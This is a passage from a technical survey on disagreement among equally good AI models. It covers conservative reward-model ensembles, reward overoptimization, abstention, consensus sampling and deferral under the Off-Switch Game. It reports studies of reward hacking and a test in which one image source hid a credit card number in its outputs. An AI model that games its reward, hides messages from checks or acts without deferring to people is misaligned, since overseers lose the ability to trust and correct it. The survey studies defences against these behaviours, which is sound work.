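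Scale is also a concern for assistants, because one assistant can repeat the same leaning to hundreds of millions of people, and rival products may share it if their developers use similar base models or data. But Creel and Hellman object to exclusion from important opportunities, and an assistant that favours "freedom" over "love" doesn't exclude anyone from these. Objecting to this kind of uniformity would require a separate argument, for example that it narrows the range of views people encounter.

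The case for accountability carries over more easily, because a developer can record how it chose a model whatever the model does. But a meta-rule is harder to write for an assistant. A lender can list the properties that matter in a yes-or-no decision, but an assistant answers questions nobody anticipated, so any list will miss many differences between the candidates. Voting is also harder, because two models can word the same advice differently or give different advice in similar words.

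The survey provides the least guidance because none of its eight cases involved a conversation with an assistant. Its most popular remedy would also be hard to apply to millions of conversations a day. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge this problem even for ordinary predictions, and suggest using better models to reduce disagreements before sending the remaining cases to people.

The arguments about hiring apply directly when an employer uses an assistant to screen job applicants. If many employers use the same assistant, an applicant it wrongly rejects could be turned down by all of them, even though an equally good model might have accepted that applicant.

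## Conservative rules, in theory and in tests

A developer with several reward models that fit the feedback equally well can score each answer with all of them and lower the value of answers whose scores differ. Researchers call this conservatism, or pessimism. A plain average isn't conservative, since in the earlier example it gave the unjudged answer C the same reward as A.

### Four rules applied to one example

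Suppose an ensemble of K reward models gives answer y the scores r₁(y), …, r_K(y). Two conservative rules turn these into a single score, which replaces the reward in training:

- Lowest score: the minimum of r₁(y), …, r_K(y)
- Mean minus spread: the mean of the scores − λ · their spread

The spread can be the standard deviation or the variance, and the developer chooses λ. Two other rules compare whole policies. Let J_r(π) be the average reward of policy π under reward r, and let R be the set of rewards that fit the feedback:

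- Best worst case: choose the π with the highest value of min J_r(π) over all r in R
- Smallest worst-case regret: choose the π with the lowest value of max [J_r(best policy for r) − J_r(π)] over all r in R

The table shows the results of applying the rules to the two reward models from the first section, before and after subtracting 5 from every score of reward model 2.

| | Values for A, B, C | Choice | Values after subtracting 5 | Choice |
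|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 1, 0, −1 | A | 1, 0, −1 | A |
| Reward model 2 | 1, 0, 3 | C | −4, −5, −2 | C |
| Mean | 1, 0, 1 | A or C | −1.5, −2.5, −1.5 | A or C |
| Lowest score (also best worst case) | 1, 0, −1 | A | −4, −5, −2 | C |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1, 0, −1 | A | −4, −5, −2 | C |
| Worst-case regret (lower is better) | 2, 3, 2 | A or C | 2, 3, 2 | A or C |

Before the subtraction, the lowest-score rule selects A because reward model 1 gives C a low score. Under the regret rule, A and C tie, because A has a regret of 2 if reward model 2 is right and C has a regret of 2 if reward model 1 is right. The regret rule has no bias against unjudged answers, since it counts a missed opportunity as heavily as a mistake. A policy that gives A and C half the time each has a worst-case regret of 1, which is lower than that of either answer alone.

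Comparisons between answers cannot reveal the subtraction, but it reverses the choice under three of the rules. Every answer's lowest score now comes from reward model 2, so ranking answers by their lowest score reproduces that model's ranking. Real reward models have the same problem because ordinary training leaves an arbitrary constant in each model's scores, and that constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

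Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty to the training loss of each reward model:

η · average of (r(x, winner) + r(x, loser))²

The penalty pushes the two scores in each compared pair to add up to zero. Reward model 1 becomes (0.5, −0.5, −1.5). Reward model 2 becomes (0.5, −0.5, 2.5) whether or not someone subtracted 5 first, so the lowest-score rule picks A again.

Fisch and colleagues remove the constant another way, by subtracting the reference policy's average reward from each reward. If the reference policy gives all three answers equally often, reward model 2 becomes (−0.33, −1.33, 1.67), and the lowest-score rule still picks A. But if reward model 2 scored C at 6 instead of 3, the rule would pick A under the first correction and C under the second. The comparisons give no reason to prefer either correction.

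### Why unjudged answers keep their old probability

Fisch and colleagues apply the worst case to the policy's improvement over the reference policy, with the usual penalty for leaving it:

maximise over π: min over r in R of [J_r(π) − J_r(π_ref)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Suppose R contains every reward function that gives A 1, B 0 and C anything from −1 to 3. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each answer a third of the time, the best policy gives A 48.7%, B 17.9% and C 33.3%. A is 2.72 times as likely as B, as the comparisons imply. C's probability stays exactly at its reference value, because raising it would do harm if C is bad and lowering it would do harm if C is good.

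Fisch and colleagues also give a shortcut, which considers the policy that ordinary training would produce from each reward in the set and keeps the one with the smallest divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π). This is equivalent to the objective above only if the set includes blends of its members. With only the two original reward models, the shortcut returns policy 1, which cuts C to 9% and does worse than the reference policy if reward model 2 is right.

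The set also has to be the right size. If it is too small, it may not contain any good approximation to the true reward. If it is too large, almost any change to the policy will score worse under some reward in the set, so the policy will barely move from its starting point.

The same idea works without a reward model. Fisch and colleagues add a term to the DPO loss, γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an answer that the reference policy can give. If A beat B once and nobody judged C, ordinary DPO does not determine C's probability, but the new loss has a single best policy. At β = 1 and γ = 0.3, that policy gives A 61%, B 6% and C 33%, so C again keeps its reference probability.

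They tested these methods on summaries, using preference data in which they varied how often the longer summary was preferred, from 20% to 80% of the time. The conservative methods performed about as well as earlier ones on unbiased data and better on biased data. For the ensemble version, they trained five reward models on subsets with different length biases so that the models would disagree about length, which a developer can do only when they know which bias to expect.

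### Robust choices and uncertain rewards

Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback and then treat it as the true one. When the task is to find a policy, they propose instead choosing the one with the smallest worst-case regret. The developer can also use the size of that regret to judge whether the feedback is good enough for the task. If the regret is too large, the developer has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

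One extreme candidate reward model can strongly affect the regret rule. If a third reward model scored C at 7, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret would give C 75% of the time instead of 50%. The best-worst-case rule would still choose A.

The rules that combine scores turn out to be closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of them from one formula:

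conservative score = −β · log[average of exp(−rᵢ/β)]

The formula's value approaches the mean score when β is large and the lowest score when β is close to zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. In the example, C gets 0.80 at β = 10 and −0.33 at β = 1, and its score approaches −1 as β shrinks. The formula has the same weakness as the lowest score, so the developer must first remove the arbitrary constants.

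Changing both minus signs to plus signs gives an optimistic rule, which Hahami and colleagues derive from a Bayesian argument. Uncertainty then raises an answer's score, and C gets 2.33 at β = 1. The trained policy would give C 73% of the time, compared with 16% under the conservative rule and 42% under the plain average. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify lowering a reward. The argument for conservatism is that training favors answers with high scores, and so tends to favor those whose scores are mistakenly high.

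The variance version also requires a reliable estimate of the variance. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five reward models, the typical error of that estimate is about 71% of the true variance. They still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate.

Banerjee and colleagues leave the scores alone and change the penalty. Their method charges the policy more for changing the probability of an answer whose reward is uncertain:

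maximise the average of r̂(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here r̂ is the estimated reward and σ² its variance. They illustrate the idea with three options, the worst of which has the least certain estimate. In 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, a policy that ignored the variance had a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing uniformly at random, which was the starting policy. Taking the variance into account reduced this to 0.15%. (That would be one and a half cases out of 1,000, so the figure probably comes from a fitted curve.)

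They also prove that a closely related method is never more likely than the ordinary method to produce a policy worse than the starting one. The proof assumes that the variances are known, that errors on different answers are independent and that each estimate is right on average. The last assumption rules out the most worrying case, in which every reward model scores the same kind of answer too highly.

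### Taking the lowest probability instead of the lowest reward

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the comparisons into separate parts and train a DPO-style policy on each. Their combined policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, after a correction for arbitrary constants.

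The correction matters because a policy's probabilities contain a hidden constant. In the first section's example, policy 1 gives A, B and C 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and policy 2 gives them 11.4%, 4.2% and 84.4%. Taking the lower probability for each answer gives 11.4%, 4.2% and 9.0%, which rescale to 46%, 17% and 37%. C's share is surprisingly large because policy 2's probabilities for A and B are low only because its probability for C is high. Barla and colleagues first centre each policy's implied rewards on the answers in the data, which here are A and B. The combined policy is then policy 1, which gives C 9%.

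There are too many possible texts to add up the lowest probability for each, so the method draws an answer from one member and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others. If the members rarely agree on an answer, this takes many attempts.

Barla and colleagues prove that, with finitely many prompts and answers, their method needs data with good coverage only of the policy it is meant to match. The conservative method from Huang and colleagues, described earlier, has the same advantage over DPO, but it requires knowing which policy generated the answers. That is often impossible, because public datasets such as UltraFeedback include answers from proprietary models. In experiments, Barla and colleagues' method improved on DPO for several models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion.

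Splitting the data doesn't guarantee disagreement where it is needed. All the members start from the same reference policy, so they may agree about an answer that none of their data cover.

### Ensembles in practice

Coste, Anwar and colleagues introduced the lowest-score and mean-minus-variance rules for RLHF ensembles in 2023 and found ensembles effective against overoptimization. Their preference labels came from a model instead of people. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human judgements, using the 25 reward models described earlier, and reached a less favourable conclusion.

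Each of their ensembles had five members. The table shows how often the summary picked by the largest reward models beat one from the starting policy, according to an even larger reward model. The ensembles used a plain average.

| Reward used to pick the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining seeds | 90% |

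Ensembles with different pretraining seeds cut the losses from 14.7% to 10%, more than twice the improvement from ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. This fits the earlier finding that models from one pretraining run share errors. The larger reward model used as the judge had learned from the same preference data, so it could share some of the smaller models' errors. Ensembles still did better than single models when the judge was a language model that had not seen those data.

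Most of the benefit came from averaging. Using the mean score usually performed at or near the top, using the lowest score was generally worse, and the conservative rules had a slight advantage only with smaller reward models on summaries. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found the same in a small test with five reward models. Each rule picked one of 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, and the lowest score and the mean minus a penalty each picked one for 13, a difference that could easily be chance. The model making the attempts was so weak that only 41% of the problems had any correct attempt.

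RLHF optimizes the reward more strongly than picking from a fixed list does. Eisenstein and colleagues still saw overoptimization when the larger model judged the results. It was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles from different pretraining runs, where only the smallest models showed it. The independent judge found more cases.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested the lowest-score and mean-minus-variance rules again, with ensembles of four. An 8-billion-parameter model supplied the preference labels and served as the true reward. Both rules still led to overoptimization.

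Dai and colleagues suggest a reason. They classed an answer as unsupported if it contained a word or word fragment that their model of the preference data would not produce at that point. Reward models predicted the true preference 75.9% of the time for supported answers and 58.1% for unsupported ones. Training made unsupported answers more common. Several reward models can all overrate such an answer, and comparing their scores then doesn't reveal the error. Dai and colleagues' method gives the lowest possible value to every unsupported word or fragment and leaves other values unchanged, regardless of whether reward models disagree. In their tests, it reached the highest true reward and kept improving where the ensembles declined.

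### Eighty policies per method

Banerjee and colleagues ran the largest test of whether conservatism makes training outcomes depend less on chance. In each of the seven pairings described earlier, they compared the 80 ordinary policies with 80 trained by the variance-aware method. The table gives the share of policies that did no better than the reference policy.

| Language model | Source of rewards | Ordinary | Variance-aware |
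|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ensemble of ten reward models | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

The share fell in all seven pairings, and in four of them the drop is too large to be chance. The other three drops, of 5 to 7 percentage points, could easily be chance with 80 policies per method. Banerjee and colleagues report these three as statistically significant, but they are not significant in a standard test on 80 runs.

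The average reward didn't change detectably in any pairing, but the variance between policies was 2.5 to 9 times smaller. So the method made the overall quality of a single training run's result more predictable. The experiment doesn't measure whether the policies also gave more similar answers to the same prompt, which is what predictive multiplicity is about.

The design also favours the method in six of the pairings. In these, the researchers drew each training reward from a range and treated the midpoint as the true reward, so the training rewards were right on average and the variance of their errors was known. Only the GPT-2 pairing used an ensemble of reward models, with a separate, larger reward model as the standard.

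The benefit also depends on some answers being much more uncertain than others. When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the permitted scores from 1–100 to 1–10, uncertainty became more even across answers. The ordinary method's variance was then 1.8 times that of the variance-aware method, down from 4.5 times.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for flaws in policies that ensembles failed to prevent. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data contained a list. After RLHF with an ensemble whose members came from different pretraining runs, about 50% of the policy's answers contained one. Three of the five members produced the same rise when used alone. In the summary task, the ensemble's policy wrote summaries twice as long as before and copied passages twice as long from the original post. Policies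 trained for factual accuracy began to leave out numbers, which every ensemble member rewarded.

A conservative rule can't correct these habits if all the members score the answers highly. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can never reveal an error that all the members share. Suppose every reward model overrates lists by one unit. Their scores are then exactly what they would be if lists were one unit better and the models were accurate. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as new human judgements or a test with known answers.

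Partly shared errors reduce the value of each additional member. If K reward models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this many independent models:

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors, at which even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8 independent ones. The estimate may be too pessimistic because they measured errors against another learned model, and any mistake by that model looks like an error that all four share.

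Disagreement among members is therefore a poor guide to how wrong their average is. Members with large independent errors disagree a lot, but their average can be accurate. If they share a large error instead, their average is wrong even though they may hardly disagree. A rule that subtracts the spread would penalise the first average much more than the second.

Searching through more answers makes the remaining error more harmful. Afrin and Shihab show that when a developer picks the best of n answers, the average score can overrate the chosen answer by at most an amount that grows in proportion to √(log n). This limit is about 1.7 times as large for the best of 64 answers as for the best of 4.

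### Whether early caution makes later training worse

Developers often train a policy on a fixed set of comparisons and then continue with reinforcement learning. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that being conservative in the first stage can increase overoptimization in the second. Conservative here means using a high β in DPO to keep the policy close to the reference policy, whether or not the rewards are uncertain.

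They trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B with three values of β, then trained each resulting model on mathematics problems using the average score of three small reward models. They measured damage by adding up how far the learned reward exceeded the share of correct answers, both relative to their starting values. The total was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

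This is weak evidence for a general rule. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, and Sahoo and colleagues report no repeats. β also affected the strength of the penalty in the second stage, so the runs differed in more than their first stage. The learned reward was behind the true one for most of the training, and the measure counts only the periods when it was ahead.

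The proposed explanation has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the policy's answers less varied, which leaves it with fewer ways to improve honestly. But the three policies' answers were almost equally varied before the second stage, and the proof in the paper's appendix shows that variety increases with β.

A weaker version of the objection doesn't depend on this experiment. Caution in the first stage limits the harm from errors in the first set of comparisons. The second stage uses different reward models with their own errors, and a policy that stayed close to its reference policy in the first stage can still exploit those errors.

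### What conservatism takes for granted

Conservative rules treat the reference policy as safe. In the example from Fisch and colleagues, C keeps its reference probability of 33% because nobody knows whether it is good. If C is harmful, the trained policy gives a harmful answer a third of the time, as the reference policy did. Fisch and colleagues note that a developer can measure improvement against any baseline policy, so the developer could use one it has tested more thoroughly. The developer would still need evidence from outside the comparisons that the baseline handles C well.

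Caution also gives worse results when the unjudged answer is an improvement. If C is truly worth 3, a policy that always answers A loses 2 units on every such prompt. A developer might accept that loss for medical advice, where a bad answer can do serious harm, but not for suggesting names for a cat.

The rules also need candidates that make different mistakes. If every member of an ensemble is based on Llama and prefers "freedom" to "love", a conservative rule leaves that preference in place. Adding a Gemma-based model would reveal the disagreement between models, but the outcome would then depend on the choice of zero point, the size of the penalty or the reference policy, none of which is evidence about which word people prefer.

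It isn't clear how much an ensemble gains from mixing base models. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining seed but used the same architecture and text source for every member. Afrin and Shihab included several families of reward model in their larger test, but both of its two-model ensembles came from a single family, so it couldn't compare mixed pairs with unmixed ones.

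## Withholding an answer when the candidates disagree

A developer can keep several candidate policies in use and withhold an answer when they disagree (abstention), whereas a conservative rule produces one policy that answers every question. Abstention trades off coverage, the share of questions answered, against the error rate among the answers given. The best tests come from classification, where agreement is easy to define because there are only a few possible outputs.

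### A vote with a statistical test

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, wanted to stop retrained models from giving the same person conflicting decisions. They aim for the mode, the output that a model trained with a random seed is most likely to give on a case. A "selective ensemble" estimates it from n retrained models:

1. Each model votes on the case.
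2. A two-sided binomial test compares the two leading outputs. It gives the chance that n fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the votes did.
3. If that chance is α or less, the ensemble gives the leading output. Otherwise it withholds the answer.

At α = 5%, 10 models must split at least 9–1 to pass the test, and 20 models at least 15–5. Five models can never pass, because they would all agree 6.25% of the time even if each chose by a fair coin flip. In the experiments, ensembles of five withheld every answer.

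For any case, the chance that the ensemble gives an output other than the mode is at most α, so the chance that two ensembles contradict each other on that case is at most 2α. The guarantee covers consistency but not correctness, since the mode can be wrong.

The table shows the results for the five non-image datasets. The last column is the share of correct answers divided by the share of cases answered.

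| Dataset | Cases on which 24 single models conflict | Withheld by 10 models | Withheld by 20 models | Accuracy of an ordinary vote of 20 | Accuracy on cases that 20 models answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 57% | 29.1% | 16.5% | 74.7% | 79.5% |
| Taiwanese credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 82.2% | 82.9% |
| Income (Adult) | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 84.2% | 85.0% |
| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 68.8% | 69.1% |
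| Seizure detection | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 97.5% | 98.1% |

No two selective ensembles of ten or more models gave contradictory answers on any test case, although one could still withhold a case that another answered. Withholding lost little on the two credit datasets, where the figures imply that an ordinary vote would have been right on only about half of the withheld cases, no better than chance. But consistency did little for accuracy on warfarin dosing, where about 31% of the answers were still wrong because the retrained models mostly made the same mistakes.

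### Unanimity among medical models

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 models to classify medical images. In the main experiment, they trained 50 models for each combination of five kinds of image and four network designs, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. At least one of the 50 models disagreed with the others on 1.2% of blood cell images with one design, and on 50% of breast ultrasounds with another.

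In this experiment, all but two of the 1,000 models had accuracies statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group. That criterion is loose. The breast ultrasound test set has only 156 images, and models whose accuracies differed by as much as 16 points still passed. For one design on abdominal CT scans, a stricter test that compares models image by image distinguished all but 12% of the other models from the best one. So some of the conflicts probably come from models that are worse than the best in their group.

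The researchers then formed groups of two, five and ten models that answered only when every member agreed. Larger groups answered for fewer images, but their answers were generally more accurate. On abdominal CT scans with the ResNet50 design, two single models agreed on 95.9% of images. When one group of ten gave an answer, a second group of ten gave the same answer 97.5% of the time. In most of the remaining 2.5% of cases, the second group probably gave no answer, since two unanimous groups of ten should almost never contradict each other.

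Unanimity and the statistical test respond differently to extra models. If 10% of all retrained models would disagree with the majority on a case, a unanimity rule answers it 35% of the time with ten models and only 12% of the time with 20. The test answers it 74% of the time with ten models and 99% with 20, because more votes make the majority clearer. Unanimity therefore suits a developer who treats any disagreement as a warning, while the test suits one who only wants the typical answer.

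Better models can also reduce the need to withhold answers. On retinal scans, a larger network raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 points. On chest X-rays, the larger network improved accuracy and agreement by a fraction of a point at most.

### Consensus sampling

Two good answers to an open question rarely match word for word, so counting votes doesn't work for generated text. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares probabilities instead. If one model wrote an answer that another was about as likely to write, the answer probably doesn't come from a fault in only one of them. The method is meant for faults that no inspection of the answer could reveal, such as a hidden message or a well-disguised security hole in code.

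The developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The developer also sets a maximum number of rounds, R. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and sample an answer y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Release y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
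4. If y isn't released, start again. After R failed rounds, withhold the answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe, so k = 3 and s = 2. The third always gives a harmful answer, C.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the two lowest | Average of all three | Chance of release once sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 0% | 15% | 33.3% | 45% |
| B | 29.9% | 69.9% | 0% | 14.95% | 33.3% | 45% |
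| C | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% | 33.4% | 0.3% |

The chance of sampling an answer is the average of its three probabilities. Multiplying that by the chance of release gives the probability that a single round returns the answer, which equals the average of its two lowest probabilities. Across all answers, these averages add up to Z = 30.05%. The algorithm therefore withholds an answer after R rounds with probability (1 − Z)^R, which is 70% for one round, 17% for five and 3% for ten. With ten rounds, users get C about 0.3% of the time, compared with 33% if the developer picked a model at random.

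Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, or 1% in this example. The average of an answer's s lowest probabilities can't exceed its average probability under the s safest models, so one round is no riskier than those models are on average. R rounds therefore carry at most R times that average risk. This holds for any set of unsafe answers, so nobody has to define the set in advance.

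The guarantee is useful only if the safe models almost never give an unsafe answer. In the first section's example, policy 1 gives the unjudged answer C 9% of the time and policy 2 gives it 84% of the time. Consensus sampling on these two policies with s = 1 and R = 10 withholds an answer only 6% of the time and gives C 34% of the time. If C is harmful, users would be better off with policy 1 alone. The method is better suited to preventing rare disasters than to handling the everyday questions that comparisons leave open.

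It also needs safe models that overlap, meaning they give similar probabilities to the same answers. Suppose two safe models differ only in style. At each of 20 points in an answer, one picks the first of two equally good wordings 70% of the time and the other picks it 30% of the time. The overlap is 60% for one choice but only about 6.5% for all 20 together. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that harmless language models may overlap very little on long answers, and suggest having a small, trusted model write the final answer using short hints from the larger ones.

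The image experiment did not test this weakness, because its two ordinary sources were the same image model and so overlapped completely. A third source hid a credit card number in its pictures. Across 30 prompts, the algorithm never released a picture with a hidden number. It withheld an answer 37% of the time with one round and never with four.

### Agreement about meaning

Another approach groups answers that mean the same thing. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) fine-tuned a base model five times on resampled versions of the same data, with different settings and seeds. They recorded the lowest and highest probability the five models gave each possible answer. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeds every other answer's highest. Otherwise it returns all the answers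 that this comparison doesn't rule out. For free text, the system merges two answers if all five models judge them equivalent.

This rule is very cautious. In the first section's example, A's probability ranges from 11.4% to 66.5%, B's from 4.2% to 24.5% and C's from 9.0% to 84.4%. The rule returns all three answers, keeping B because its highest probability exceeds A's lowest, even though both policies give A a higher probability than B. A less cautious rule, which drops an answer if another answer is more probable under every candidate policy, would remove B and leave A and C.

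Across three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the system answered 73–91% of multiple-choice questions, and 89–98% of those answers were right. It answered 31–48% of free-text questions about a passage, and more than 90% of those answers were right. When the researchers replaced the passage with a wrong one, the system answered only 4–8% of the questions.

They also compared the methods by having each answer only the 80% of questions on which it was most confident. The table gives the error rates for Gemma-2-9B.

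| Questions | Base model | One fine-tuned model with simulated variation in its weights | Average of five fine-tuned models | Lowest probability among the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about a passage | 20.5% | 16.5% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| Trivia with a passage | 29.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 8.5% |
| Trivia without a passage | 26.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% | 15.5% |
| Elementary science | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
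| Harder science | 5.7% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 4.7% |

Having five models helped most on trivia questions asked without a passage. Using the lowest of the five models' probabilities instead of their average changed the error rate by at most one point. As with the conservative rules, most of the benefit came from having several models and little from how they were combined.

These questions have correct answers, so they don't directly test disagreement about preferences. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) comes closer. It uses a language model to judge which of two answers people would prefer, and the judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold. The developer sets the threshold so that the verdicts match the human majority at a chosen rate. But the method relies on the judge's own confidence. There seem to be no published tests in which disagreement among several reward models decides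 whether an assistant answers.

A developer can set a similar threshold for any measure of uncertainty, including disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate at each threshold on questions with known answers, adds a margin for chance, and picks the most permissive threshold that meets the target error rate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers are wrong, a developer would need about 300 answered test questions with no errors. The result does not hold if users ask different kinds of questions from those in the test.

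### When all the candidates are wrong

Suppose five models each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and the system answers only when all five agree. If their errors are independent, it answers 33% of the questions and gets only 0.1% of those wrong. Now suppose that half of each model's errors are on questions that all five get wrong, and the rest are still independent. The system then answers 60% of the questions, but 17% of its answers are wrong, so withholding 40% of the answers reduces the error rate by only three points.

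Real models do share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Relying on agreement among repeated samples from one model is no safer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, looked at hard science questions on which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer in at least 80% of 50 attempts. That answer was wrong on 48% of those questions.

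Agreement doesn't show that a request is harmless, either. In the experiments of Manchingal and colleagues, the five versions of Gemma agreed on a first word for 97% of harmful requests, which they refused, but for only 38% of ordinary ones.

### Who goes without an answer

An overall withholding rate can hide large differences between users. A rate of 3% could mean 1% for 95% of users and 41% for the other 5%. Candidates tend to disagree where data are scarce, so people with unusual circumstances would probably go without an answer more often. Tests of selective ensembles are consistent with this, but they compare datasets rather than groups of people. With 20 models, the ensemble withheld an answer in 16.5% of cases in the German credit data, which has only 800 training records, and in less than 4% of cases in each of the other six datasets.

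Withholding also loses some correct answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained single models to withhold answers when unsure. On the mathematics problems that one of these models declined to answer, a model that almost always answers was right 33.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% on all the problems. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, answering the declined problems would have scored about −0.33 per problem. Withholding was therefore the better choice unless a missing answer scores lower than that.

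Manchingal and colleagues give a general version of this calculation. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −κ and withholding scores 0, the system should answer when the lowest probability is at least κ/(1 + κ). For κ = 9, the threshold is 90%. But getting no answer may harm someone who asks whether their symptoms need an ambulance. If withholding scores −c instead, the threshold falls to (κ − c)/(1 + κ), which is 50% for κ = 9 and c = 4. A developer therefore needs different thresholds for different kinds of questions, and can't work out the penalties from disagreement among the candidates.

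Besides giving one answer or none, the system could show the user a set of possible answers or pass the question to a person. On multiple-choice questions, Manchingal and colleagues' sets contained 1.1 to 1.5 options on average and included the right one 89–98% of the time.

### More varied candidates, and what they cost

The usual remedy for shared errors is to use more varied candidates. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combined five models of similar size from different developers. They sampled two answers from each and measured how similar in meaning one model's answers were to those of the whole group. Even among the 5% of answers on which a model was most self-consistent, wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than right ones did. Using this measure to decide which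 answers to withhold worked better than using self-consistency, when both methods used ten samples in total. The measure was most informative for questions with a single correct answer, which questions about preferences often lack.

Running five fine-tuned models takes five times as much compute as running one, and consensus sampling may need many rounds. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) reduce the compute needed by having a second model read the answer without writing its own. They withhold the answer if the second model gives its words a low probability. On exam questions, this signal ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. Methods that generate additional answers can do better, but they take ten to a hundred times more compute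 per question. The second model didn't have to be stronger than the first on these questions.

Mixing models from different developers may not add much variety, however. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rate was only about two percentage points higher when the models came from the same company. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found across 67 models that the gains from combining come from using models that fail on different questions, not from adding more models. A developer would therefore have to test each candidate on questions with known answers to see which ones it gets wrong.

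More varied candidates also disagree more often about things that don't matter. A group with both Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models might withhold an answer because some models score "freedom" higher and others score "love" higher, although either answer would be harmless. Models from different developers have usually been trained on different feedback, so they aren't strictly a candidate set.

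## Handing the decision back to people

When its candidate policies disagree, a system can ask a person and act on the reply, which is called deferral. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how uncertain the system is, how often people make mistakes and what their time is worth. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this trade-off with a simple game between a person and a robot.

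### Why uncertainty makes asking worthwhile

The robot is considering one action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to maximise the action's value to the person, but only the person knows that value. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −2. Acting at once is then worth 0 on average, the same as switching off. A person who never errs allows the action only when it is worth +2, so asking first is worth 1 on average. The numbers match the first section's example, in which one reward model scores the unjudged answer C two units below A and the other scores it two units above. If the two models are equally likely to be right, asking someone who knows which answer is better gains one unit on average over always giving A or always giving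 C.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a faultless person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the action could be either good or bad. Real people make mistakes and their time costs something. If a person gives the wrong reply with probability e and asking costs c, then

value of asking = ½ · 2(1 − e) − ½ · 2e − c = 1 − 2e − c

With a 10% error rate and a cost of 0.2, asking is worth 0.6. With a 50% error rate, the reply carries no information.

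The robot may also start out fairly confident. If it gives the action a probability p of being good, and p is at least 50%, acting at once is worth 4p − 2 and asking is worth 2p − 2e − c. Asking is better when

1 − p > e + c/2

So the robot should ask when its own chance of being wrong exceeds the person's by more than half the cost of asking.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Ask a faultless person for free | Ask a person who errs 5% of the time | Same person, at a cost of 0.1 |
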